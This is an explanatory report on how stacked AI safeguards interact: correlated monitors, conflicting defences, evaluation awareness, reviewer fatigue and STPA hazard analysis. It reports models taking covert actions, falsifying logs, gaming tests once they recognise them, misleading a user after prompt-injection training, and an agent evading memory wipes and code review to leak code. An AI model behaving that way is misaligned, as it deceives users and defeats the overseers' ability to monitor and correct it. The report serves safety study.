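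If 5% of harmful requests contain the phrase, about 79 get through, which is still fewer than the 100 that got through before the company added the classifier. Above about 7%, the company would have been safer with the main model alone and no new dataset. People who know the phrase will presumably use it every time, so the share could rise quickly. The company's ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because none of the test requests contain the phrase.

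An update made in good faith can have the same effect. If a company replaces its base model and rebuilds the chatbot, classifier and monitor from the new one on the same day, any new blind spot appears in all three. Keeping the old monitor running for a few weeks would leave one layer that the update could not have damaged.

Overlap can also do harm when layers vote, because layers with the same blind spots can outvote one that is right. If each of three judges has a 60% chance of being wrong on a difficult input, the majority is wrong 65% of the time. In Kohli's study, the best single judge was right 84.2% of the time on one dataset, while the panel of nine that included it was right 77.7% of the time.

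### The case for a related monitor

A developer may still be right to choose a monitor closely related to the main model. The most capable models available to a company are often its own, and a weaker monitor from elsewhere may fail to understand a complicated plan. A related monitor can also have better information. The probe in Anthropic's latest classifier system reads the main model's internal activity, and it works well even though it depends completely on that model.

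The results of Hossain and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what diversity costs. For two judges with error rates *p* and *q* and an error correlation of ρ:

P(both err) = p × q + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

The leading models, GPT, Claude and Grok, erred on about 8% of comparisons, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56 with one another. Small open models erred on about 34%, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. If these averages held for individual pairs, a second leading model would be right on about 40% of the comparisons that the first got wrong, while a small open model would be right on about 55% of them, despite making four times as many errors overall.

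Two leading models would disagree on about 6% of comparisons, while a leading model and a small one would disagree on about 35%, usually because the small one was wrong. Someone has to settle all of those disagreements, or the developer has to accept many false alarms.

If the judges simply vote, the weaker ones can help or hurt. On the general dataset, the three leading models together were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven, including five small open models. On the safety dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68% for the leading models together.

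If there is money for only one monitor, it makes sense to choose the one that catches the most of the main model's mistakes, even if it comes from the same model family as the main model. A second monitor from that family, or one built on a rival company's equally capable model, is probably a poor use of any remaining budget. Simple text-matching rules are cheaper and may add more, as they did in Yang's experiment.

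## Safety measures that alter the same model

Two safety measures that change the same model can undo each other even if each works well alone. A second round of training adjusts the same weights as the first, so it can overwrite the first measure or remove a property that measure relies on. It can also teach the model to recognise tests, and then the developer no longer knows how well either measure works.

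### A watermark that a later defence erases

A company can plant a backdoor in its own image classifier as a watermark, so that it can try to prove ownership if the model is stolen. Before training, it adds a small white square to some of the training images and gives those images a label of its choosing. The trained model then gives that label to any image with the square, and the company can check whether a suspect model does the same.

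Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, tested a watermark together with a backdoor defence on a small model that sorts pictures of clothing into ten types. They marked 10% of the training images with a square, and the watermark worked on 99.9% of marked test images. They then applied the defence, which is meant to remove backdoors planted by attackers and retrains the last layers of the model on a clean sample of the data. Afterwards the watermark worked on only 10.2% of marked images, about the same as in a model that never had one. The watermark is itself a backdoor, so the defence removes it as readily as an attacker's. They tried six combinations of square size and number of marked images, and the watermark didn't survive in any of them.

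The company could use a different kind of watermark. Once the model is in use, it can return a deliberately wrong answer to 0.2% of queries, so that anyone who copies the model by training on its answers also copies the mistakes. Duddu and colleagues combined this with adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it. The clothing model classified 80.4% of altered images correctly, compared with 76.6% with adversarial training alone, and the watermark still appeared in the copied model every time. The two defences are compatible because adversarial training changes the weights, while the watermark changes only a few answers afterwards. Szyller and Asokan had earlier found that adversarial training suppresses backdoor watermarks, so of the two kinds, the company can combine only the one that changes answers with adversarial training.

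Duddu and colleagues define two ways for an earlier defence and a later one to interact:

- **Conflict:** the earlier defence makes use of a risk that the later one protects against, or the later defence overrides the earlier one's changes.
- **Alignment:** neither defence affects the other's risk, or the earlier one also reduces the risk that the later one targets, or the earlier one is a more general form of the later one, so that getting the first brings the second for free.

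The erasure of the watermark is a conflict of the first kind, because the watermark used a backdoor and the later defence removes backdoors. In the four-term formula, a conflict counts as degradation.

### How well a flowchart predicts conflicts

Testing every pair of defences takes a lot of work, so Duddu and colleagues devised Def\Con, a method that predicts conflicts from only a few facts about each defence. The first step is to check whether both defences act at the same stage (before, during or after training). If they do, Def\Con predicts a conflict whenever the later defence changes the whole model or the whole dataset, since that would override the earlier one. If they act at different stages, it predicts a conflict only when the earlier defence uses a risk that the later one reduces.

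Def\Con was right about seven of eight pairs that other researchers had already tested. This is weak evidence because Duddu and colleagues had refined the method on earlier work. They then tested 30 new pairs on the clothing pictures and photographs of faces, and the method was right about 27.

This is a good result, but it slightly overstates how well the method works, because most of the pairs were compatible. Eight of the 30 pairs conflicted, and Def\Con found five of them. Every conflict it predicted was real, so developers should take its warnings seriously but be more careful when it predicts no conflict. Changing the settings later resolved one of the three conflicts it had missed.

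Another of the missed conflicts involved adversarial training followed by pruning, which deletes parts of the network to weaken backdoors. Pruning reduced accuracy on altered clothing pictures from 76.6% to 46.0%, and on altered faces from 37.4% to zero. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the same parameters handle altered images and store backdoors. This looks like an override by their definition, but the flowchart checks for overrides only when both defences act at the same stage. Checking every pair would have caught this conflict, but it would also have wrongly rejected four compatible pairs.

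Almost all the evidence comes from small image classifiers. Duddu and colleagues also left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training, and the flowchart would predict a conflict for all ten. Such pairs matter most for language models, which developers train for many purposes in turn, so a rule that rejects every such pair is not much use to those developers.

There is some evidence that later training weakens earlier safety training in language models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 open models from 13 families and concluded that post-training and distillation may systematically degrade safety training.

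### Side effects on other risks

A defence can also change a model's exposure to a risk that the defence's designers did not consider. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) surveyed such effects in *SoK*. One of their main examples is adversarial training, which makes membership inference easier. In this attack, an outsider works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which could embarrass that person if the data came from a dating app.

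They suggest that overfitting and memorisation lie behind most of these side effects. A model overfits if it does better on its training data than on new data. Its memorisation of a single record is:

memorisation = P(correct label, if trained with the record) − P(correct label, if trained without it)

If training on a record raises a model's chance of labelling it correctly from 40% to 95%, memorisation is 0.55, and an attacker can exploit that difference. Adversarial training requires the model to correctly label each training record and many slightly altered copies of it, which can make the model depend more on those records.

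*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) describes a software library for measuring such effects directly. It applies a defence and then runs attacks that the defence was not designed to stop. In one experiment, the researchers trained a language model with three billion parameters using differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence a model. An attacker had planted a backdoor in some of the 67,349 training records.

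With 67 poisoned records, privacy training cut the attack's success rate from 98.9% to 2.0%. With 673, the attack still worked about half the time, and with 3,367 it worked 98.6% of the time. A few dozen poisoned records work only if each has a large influence on the model, but several thousand can shift it together even if each has little. A researcher who tested only one of these numbers could have concluded that privacy training stops backdoors or that it has no effect on them.

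Waheed and colleagues tested whether adversarial training has the side effect of making a person's race or sex easier to infer from a model, and they found no consistent effect. On one set of faces, accuracy at guessing race rose from 66.8% to 72.4% as the training got stronger, then fell to 67.8% with even stronger training.

While training Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found a side effect of its defense against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads. Anthropic had trained the model to ignore suspicious material from its tools. In a test, an automated auditor gave an unfinished version of the model fake search results reporting that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model ignored the results, which the user could not see, and wrote a cheerful summary of progress in interpretability from memory, as though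 the search had found nothing unusual.

Anthropic thinks the model most likely misled the user because of its training against prompt injection, which was meant to protect users from attackers. While the model was answering, its internal activity included a pattern that researchers associate with ignoring prompt injections and another associated with fake explanations. Anthropic saw only two such cases, both in unfinished versions, and saw no sign that the training had made the model more deceptive in general.

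### Training a model not to scheme

Pre-release tests are also a safeguard layer, since a developer can hold back and fix a model that fails them. Training can weaken this layer, much as penalising the chain of thought can weaken a monitor.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports the best-known example, from a project with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. A scheming model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing different ones. The researchers measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

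Researchers trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert actions, require the model to report violations, and tell it to refuse and alert someone if it can't comply. The researchers hoped that a model that reasons from principles would behave well in unfamiliar situations, whereas one only punished for scheming might learn to scheme more carefully.

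The tests covered more than 180 situations, which other researchers had built separately from the training tasks. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. In conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, deception fell much less, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that the two measurements are not directly comparable, but says awareness of being tested is one possible reason for the difference.

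The trained models had become more aware that they were being tested, and a model might behave well for that reason alone. To test this, the researchers edited the models' reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed remarks about being tested and decreased when they inserted them, so awareness causes some of the good behaviour in tests. The edits can't show how much of the thirtyfold improvement comes from awareness, and they don't affect any awareness that the model leaves out of its written reasoning.

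As a rough calculation, suppose the training only helped o3 recognise tests, and that o3 always behaves well when it recognises one. For covert actions to fall from 13% to 0.4%, it would have to recognise about 97% of the tests in which it would otherwise have acted covertly. If it recognised 80% of them, its covert rate without recognition would be 2%, five times the measured rate but less than a sixth of the original.

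The training probably made a real difference, though a smaller one than the test results suggest. The main doubt is that tests that tempt a model to misbehave may also be the easiest for it to recognise as tests.

### Awareness that comes from ordinary training

o3 was already becoming more aware of tests before its anti-scheming training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI studied an earlier stage of o3's development, when reinforcement learning was improving its abilities and safety training had not begun. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model reasoned that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks tested alignment.

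OpenAI uses "metagaming" for a broader habit of reasoning about scoring or oversight that is not part of the scenario, such as guessing that hidden tests will check some code. Metagaming also became more common, including in a scenario where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length. OpenAI's explanation is that reinforcement learning may favour such reasoning because it helps a model earn reward.

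The safety training that followed had mixed effects. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of attempts, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. When the model had to admit that it could not finish an impossible coding task, metagaming barely changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a third scenario, where the model learns that a high score on a set of questions will block its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

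The log results look best but are hard to interpret. The model may have learned to act honestly, or it may only have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight, and OpenAI says it can't yet tell which. In the deployment scenario, the model reasoned about oversight more often and also behaved worse, which complicates the idea that such awareness simply makes test results look too good.

Researchers can look in a model's internal activity for awareness of being tested that the model doesn't write down. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, searched six open models for an internal pattern that separates test prompts from everyday ones. In every model, the pattern at the best layer correctly ranked a random test prompt against a random everyday prompt more than 70% of the time. Yet on questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each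 model's answers gave no sign of awareness, and the pattern barely predicted which answers did.

Counting written remarks may therefore miss a good deal of awareness. But 70% is not very far above the 50% expected by chance. The test prompts also differed from the everyday ones in subject and style, so the pattern may partly reflect those differences. Heidari and colleagues could track the pattern through training in two of the models. It was already present in the base model, became clearer after the first round of fine-tuning, and then stayed about the same.

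Developers can at least avoid training on material that resembles their tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became steadily more aware of evaluations during post-training. According to *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, this may be because Sonnet 4.5's training included prompts resembling honeypots, scenarios that deliberately offer a model a chance to misbehave. Anthropic, which also uses honeypots as tests, left these prompts out of Opus 4.5's training and removed other training that had "accidentally encouraged" reasoning about tests. Opus 4.5 still mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5, though less often than Haiku 4.5.

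Anthropic also used interpretability tools to estimate how Opus 4.5 would behave if it were much less aware of being tested. The estimated behaviour was only slightly worse than the measured behaviour and still much better than that of the older Opus 4.1. This is the most direct evidence that a test can still be informative when the model is aware of being tested, although it depends on how well the tools detect this awareness.

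The problem persists. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi notes that this 2026 model mentions being tested more than its recent predecessors did, although another set of tests suggested the opposite. Heidari and colleagues cite a case from an Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. The evaluator was right to decline, since a clean result would have been very weak evidence that the model was aligned.

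### Filtered data and circuit breaking

Some measures that alter the same model work better together. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch after removing documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The stricter of their two filters removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining data. The models had much less of the targeted knowledge than an unfiltered model and did about as well on other subjects.

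The researchers compared the filter with circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material. Circuit breaking leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place, and it quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same training did not affect the filtered models, because they had no hidden knowledge to recover. They even withstood 10,000 steps of training on relevant biology papers.

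The filter has a different weakness. A model can use information it never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well, while models with circuit breaking mostly failed to use the abstracts. Models with both defences resisted this attack too, and were harder to break by showing them worked examples or tampering with their internal activity.

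An attacker who can change the weights can still defeat both safeguards by training the model further, which removes the circuit breaking, and then supplying the missing information in the prompt. None of the models resisted this attack. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can already find the right documents may not gain much from the model. A company can also prevent the further training by keeping its weights private.

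O'Brien and colleagues also tried supplementing the filter by training some models on deliberately false documents about dangerous biology, hoping to make the remaining knowledge less reliable. Instead, the filtered models often did better on the test of dangerous knowledge. False documents should not teach true facts, so the researchers suspect that the models became familiar enough with the subject to guess well. Guessing can work well on this test. In its original version, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while choosing at random would score 25%.

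Two measures work together if the later one preserves what the earlier one depends on. Data filtering works as long as later training doesn't supply the missing knowledge, and most training doesn't. Circuit breaking depends on the weights staying close to where it left them, so it makes sense to apply it last and test it again after any further training. A backdoor watermark depends on a behaviour that backdoor defences are designed to remove, so an owner who plans to use such a defence later should choose another kind of watermark.

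A test for scheming works only if the model treats it like ordinary work, and almost any training can make that less likely. Running the same test again won't reveal this problem, because a model that has learned to recognise the test may pass it. The developer needs new tests that don't resemble the training, or evidence from real use.

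## How people and review capacity respond to added layers

Adding a safeguard layer can make the people who review and manage the system less effective, even if every model and filter performs as before. Reviewers may check less carefully, managers may accept more risk, and the new layer's alerts leave the same reviewers less time for each alert. The last effect follows from arithmetic, but the case for the first two comes mostly from nuclear weapons and spaceflight and applies to AI largely by analogy.

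### Sagan on nuclear guards

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could backfire. An added unit can cause a failure that disables all the others (a "common-mode error"). People can slack off because they expect colleagues to make up for it ("social shirking"). People who feel better protected can take bigger risks ("overcompensation").

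Sagan illustrates common-mode error with aircraft engines, in a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. An extra engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy them. He assumes that 40% of engine failures do this. If each engine has a 1% chance of failing on a flight, and the plane can fly on any one engine, the chance of losing the plane is 1% with one engine, 0.8% with two and 1.2% with three. Adding guards carries a similar risk, because any new recruit could be a traitor.

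The arithmetic of shirking depends on how much each guard slackens. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, explains that Sagan's model starts with one guard who is 75% effective and takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness each time another joins. Bunn tried multiplying by 0.85 or 0.95 instead. If any one guard can stop an attack and the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, the three versions give these chances of stopping it:

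| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considers Sagan's version less plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think a sixth guard makes the other five useless. But no public data show which column is closest to the truth. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, though a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions about how guards behave.

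Adding guards can also make each guard more effective. Guards at some US plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, so reinforcements might persuade them to stay and fight.

### Six missiles and two O-rings

In *On the Brink*, a book review in The American Scholar, Sagan described a nuclear case of people relying on one another. In August 2007, a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. According to Sagan, nobody double-checked because everyone assumed that someone else would. The plane stood on runways at the two bases for more than 24 hours in total without the guards that nuclear weapons require. The pilots thought the missiles carried conventional warheads, so they would not have followed the emergency procedures for nuclear weapons if the plane had run into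 trouble in the air.

His main example of overcompensation is the *Challenger* launch in January 1986. Two rubber O-rings sealed a joint in the shuttle's booster rocket, the second as a backup for the first. On the night before the launch, engineers worried that the cold would slow the first ring's movement into place. Four senior managers at Thiokol, the company responsible for the booster, at first supported a delay but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold stiffened both rings, and the shuttle exploded.

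Others attribute the decision to pressure to launch on schedule or, like the sociologist Diane Vaughan, to rules and habits that had made growing risks seem acceptable. The managers' own statements show that the backup reassured them, but not that they would have insisted on a delay without it.

### Complexity and hidden decay

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that redundancy makes systems harder to understand. According to *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), he argued that the space shuttle had so many backups that even its designers found its workings mysterious. Backups also need equipment to detect a failure and switch over, and that equipment can fail too. Adding a backup for it doesn't remove the problem, because the new backup would need another switch.

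Confidence in backups can lead people to dismiss a warning. Before 1982, the aviation industry thought a Boeing 747 was so unlikely to lose all four engines that it taught pilots to treat signs of this as an instrument fault. That year, a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean, and all four engines stopped. The crew restarted them after gliding down out of the cloud. The equivalent mistake in AI would be to dismiss one layer's alarm because three other layers had raised none.

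The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argues in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that when several defences protect against the same accident, they are likely to degenerate over time if cost pressure dominates. He reasons that breaking one defence usually has no visible effect, so staff under pressure to save money or effort get no warning when they take a shortcut. Whether the shortcut is safe depends on what people in other departments have done to the other defences.

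Suppose an AI company faces ten harmful cases a month and has three independent layers that each miss 10% of them. It should expect one incident every 100 months. If one layer stops working without anyone noticing, the expected rate rises tenfold, to one incident every ten months. The company would still have about a 55% chance of getting through the next six months without an incident, in which case its accident record would give no sign that the layer had failed.

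### Two detectors and one review team

In an invented example, an AI company's agents take 100 harmful actions a day. A detector flags 80 of them and also raises 5,000 false alarms. The company's reviewers can read 6,000 alerts a day, so they read every alert and stop all 80 flagged actions.

The company then adds a second detector. It flags 50 of the harmful actions, including 10 that the first one misses, and raises 10,000 false alarms, all different from the first detector's. Together, the detectors now flag 90 of the 100 harmful actions, which looks like an improvement when the detectors are tested alone. But after the software merges duplicate alerts, the reviewers face about 15,000 and can read only 40% of them.

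| Arrangement | Harmful actions stopped per day |
|---|---|
| First detector only | 80 |
| Both detectors, alerts read in random order | 36 |
| Both detectors, alerts raised by both read first | 60 |
| Both detectors, first detector's alerts read first | 81 |

When reviewers read alerts in random order, adding the second detector cuts the number of harmful actions the company stops by more than half. The first detector still flags the same 80 harmful actions, but reviewers now read only about 32 of those alerts. In the four-term formula, the first detector and its reviewers count as one layer, and that layer's miss rate rises from 20% to 68%. Even if the second detector flagged every harmful action, the company would stop only about 40.

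Reading the oldest alerts first doesn't help for long. The backlog grows by about 9,000 alerts a day, so after a week a new alert waits more than ten days. If the reviewers instead try to read every alert, they have 40% of the usual time for each one and will presumably recognise fewer of the harmful ones.

The last row shows that a sensible reading order can prevent the harm, but the second detector then adds only one stopped action a day. To stop the other nine it catches, the company has to hire more reviewers or make the detector much more precise.

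### Programmers and passing checks

People often accept an AI system's work once an automatic check has passed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed small tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects, even though they had been warned that the checks covered only basic functions. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed.

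Seeing a check fail had little lasting effect on whether programmers fixed hidden defects. When a task with a hidden defect came right after one whose checks had failed, programmers fixed the defect 12 times out of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it once out of 11. These samples are small, and some tasks were much harder than others, but the difference remained after adjusting for difficulty.

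The experiment shows that people can be confident and wrong after a check passes. It can't show that the check made them less careful, because every task had checks. To measure that, researchers would have to give some programmers the same defective code without any checks.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated output too much and discount evidence against it. Experiments on this bias have the same limitation when used as evidence about added layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably.

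Automation bias may also be weaker among professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four studies that did not find it used experts on tasks that matched their work, while five of the nine that did used paid online workers with no stake in the result. The few studies that found the bias in experts doing realistic work had much weaker evidence of it.

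### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

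Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Two other figures are better evidence of how carefully users review. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic also tested people's attention directly. An outside firm had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Part of that drop may come from differences between people who had short sessions and those who had long ones.

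An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. The testers had caught 6 of the 116 it missed. If they had behaved the same way as a second layer behind the classifier, they would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%. But they might have done better with fewer requests to read, and people working on their own code have more to lose than testers in an artificial environment.

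Developers describe similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The seven types included reading secret files and running destructive commands.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed their agent's code often approved its actions without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that chance could easily explain. If developers treated one check as a substitute for the other, the careful code reviewers should have had the higher rate. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to review actions less, and the survey found no sign that they made up for it with other safeguards. Because the survey relied on self-reported habits, it can't establish what caused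 them.

### Replacing manual approval with a classifier

In one documented case, Anthropic relaxed a safeguard in Claude Code because another existed. In March 2026, it released an optional preview of auto mode, in which the classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. From August 14, auto mode was the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans, so users who had not chosen otherwise no longer approved each action themselves.

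This resembles the decision Sagan warned about, but Anthropic had tested the replacement against what it replaced. The testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11%, so the number of dangerous commands would have to rise almost eightfold before the classifier missed more of them than the testers did. Some increase is likely, because auto mode lets agents work for longer without interruption. Anthropic says business customers who adopted it complete about 25% more code changes, far less than an eightfold increase.

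The comparison is less favourable for a careful user. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 overreaching actions from real use inside Anthropic, so a user who catches 95% of dangerous commands would have been better off with manual approval. Someone who had turned the checks off gains a great deal. Anthropic said the change was "arguably a regression" for someone who had been carefully approving every action, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

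Auto mode may also improve the remaining human checks. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. People may read requests more closely when they get a few about actions that a classifier has already found suspicious than when they get hundreds about routine ones. Anthropic's published tests don't measure this.

### Keeping the benefits of redundancy

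The strongest argument against Sagan and Perrow comes from aviation. Downer calls redundancy the most important engineering tool for achieving high reliability, and says all civil aircraft depend heavily on it. US regulators expect each safety-critical part of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, which would be hard to achieve without backups. Downer adds that critics of redundancy object to the calculations that treat backups as independent, and rarely to the backups themselves.

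Reason, whose work covers nuclear power as well as aviation, also credited engineered safety measures with largely protecting many hazardous technologies from single failures. Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, accepted that redundant parts are rarely independent but held that adding one still generally makes failure less likely. George Apostolakis, in *Redundancy and nuclear security* (2004), thought that redundancy as Sagan discussed it had little relevance to nuclear security.

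These replies support adding layers in general, but most of the evidence concerns machines. Unlike a spare engine, a person may make less effort after learning that there are other layers. When the added layer is a person, or a person has to act on its alerts, the developer also has to manage how people respond.

Giving each check a named owner who can't pass the job to the next layer can help. Redwood Research suspected that the lack of such an owner led to Anthropic's accidental grading of its models' reasoning. Requiring two people for a critical step can also protect against a traitor, but only if both people check it. Bunn points out that a larger guard force makes the two-person rule easier to staff.

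Developers can have reviewers record a judgement before they see another layer's decision. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI advice. Recording a judgement first takes more time per case, so it suits a small number of important decisions better than a queue of thousands.

Bunn recommends that people outside the guard force design the exercises that test it, because guards are unlikely to suspect themselves of shirking. Guards also know when an exercise is under way, which probably makes them more attentive than usual. An AI company can avoid this by putting harmless test cases into the ordinary review queue without warning, as Anthropic did with its altered permission requests. It can then compare the share that reviewers catch before and after it adds another layer.

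Alarm limits address the overload directly. In the invented example, the second detector could raise at most about 900 false alarms a day before it displaced any of the first detector's alerts. But limiting false alarms also means catching fewer real problems, an effect Anthropic measured on the early version of its classifier. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a second stage cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

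## Finding harmful interactions before deployment

A developer can find many harmful interactions before release by tracing how each safeguard layer affects the others, then testing the suspect pairs with each layer switched on and off. A list of layers is a poor guide because it omits the links between them. In the monitoring example, the link between the monitor's flags and the training score caused the harm.

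### Leveson's accident model

Nancy Leveson, the critic of the Swiss cheese model, built her own accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), around such links. Electronic Design's *Why current safety analysis methods fail at covering lethal system designs* explains that STAMP treats safety as a problem of control rather than of preventing failures.

A controller in this model is any person, team or program that directs something else. It issues control actions and uses the feedback it receives to form a process model, meaning its beliefs about what it controls. According to *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, accidents often happen when the process model is wrong.

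Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft coming in to land. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, and the vibration produces a touchdown signal while the craft is still in the air. The computer responds to the signal by switching off the thruster. The craft crashes, though an engineer looking for a broken part might find none.

STPA, the hazard analysis introduced earlier, applies this model to a particular system. The manual is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018), and the method has four steps:

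1. Define the losses to prevent, the boundary of the system, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss in bad enough conditions.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls what, and what feedback comes back.
3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe. It might be missing when needed, harmful when given, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time.
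4. Work out the loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen or why a correct one might have no effect.

### A grader, a monitor and a patching team

Suppose a company is training a coding model. A grader scores the model's work, and a monitor reads its reasoning. When the monitor catches the model exploiting a flaw in a training task, staff fix the flaw. The loss to prevent is customers relying on software that doesn't work. The hazard is that staff deploy a model without knowing that it cheats.

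| From | To | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | Model | Control: a score for each attempt |
| Model | Grader | Feedback: the finished code |
| Model | Monitor | Feedback: the written reasoning |
| Monitor | Staff | Feedback: flags |
| Staff | Training tasks | Control: patches |
| Staff | Model | Control: approval for use |

A list of safeguards would show a monitor and a patching process, both apparently useful, but it would not show that they form a loop. Staff patch the cheats that the monitor flags. The patches change which cheats still earn a good score, the scores change the model, and the model's new reasoning determines what the monitor flags next. The monitor therefore affects training, even though it has no direct control over the model.

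The staff's process model is their estimate of how often the model cheats, and they have only the flags to base it on. Patching could be unsafe in each of the four ways. The staff might never patch a flaw because the monitor never flags anyone exploiting it. They might patch a task so narrowly that the model learns a subtler version of the same trick. They might patch too late, after the model has learned to look for flaws everywhere. Or they might stop too soon, which gives this unsafe control action:

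*The staff stop patching while the model still cheats in ways that the monitor does not flag.*

At least two scenarios lead there. In one, the remaining cheats exploit flaws that the flagged cheats never used. In the other, a software error lets the grader read the reasoning, as happened at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the model learns to write reasoning that looks clean. The staff get the same feedback in both cases, which is no flags at all, but more patching can fix only the first. The corresponding safety constraint is:

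*The staff must not stop patching until a check that has never influenced training shows that cheating has fallen below an agreed rate.*

To meet the constraint, the staff need a new source of feedback. If they only made the existing monitor more accurate on old examples, they would still be judging the model by a signal that had shaped its training.

### Published analyses of AI developers

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines an imagined AI company whose research agent might try to leak its code. The company's safeguards include two monitors, a human auditor, code review, and a procedure that wipes the agent's memory between tasks.

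In one loss scenario, an agent could get past two of those safeguards, the memory wipe and code review. The agent makes small changes to files it is allowed to edit and reads them back after the wipe, so it can continue a plan across many tasks. Code review checks the agent's requests for files but overlooks the pattern of small, frequent changes. This could happen even if the wipe works perfectly on the agent's own memory and each edit looks harmless.

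In another scenario, the auditor reads what the agent has written, which gives the agent a chance to persuade the auditor that malicious code is safe. If the auditor's approval overrides a monitor's suspicion, adding the audit could let through code that the company would otherwise have blocked. Mylius also found non-technical causes, such as security staff who detect a leak but lack the authority to stop an important project.

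The demonstration was narrow. Mylius lists 18 hazards but analyses only one, in which the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. He leaves out the work done before deployment, so the analysis could not have found a monitor losing its value during training. He doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these scenarios, and no second team analysed the same system with another method.

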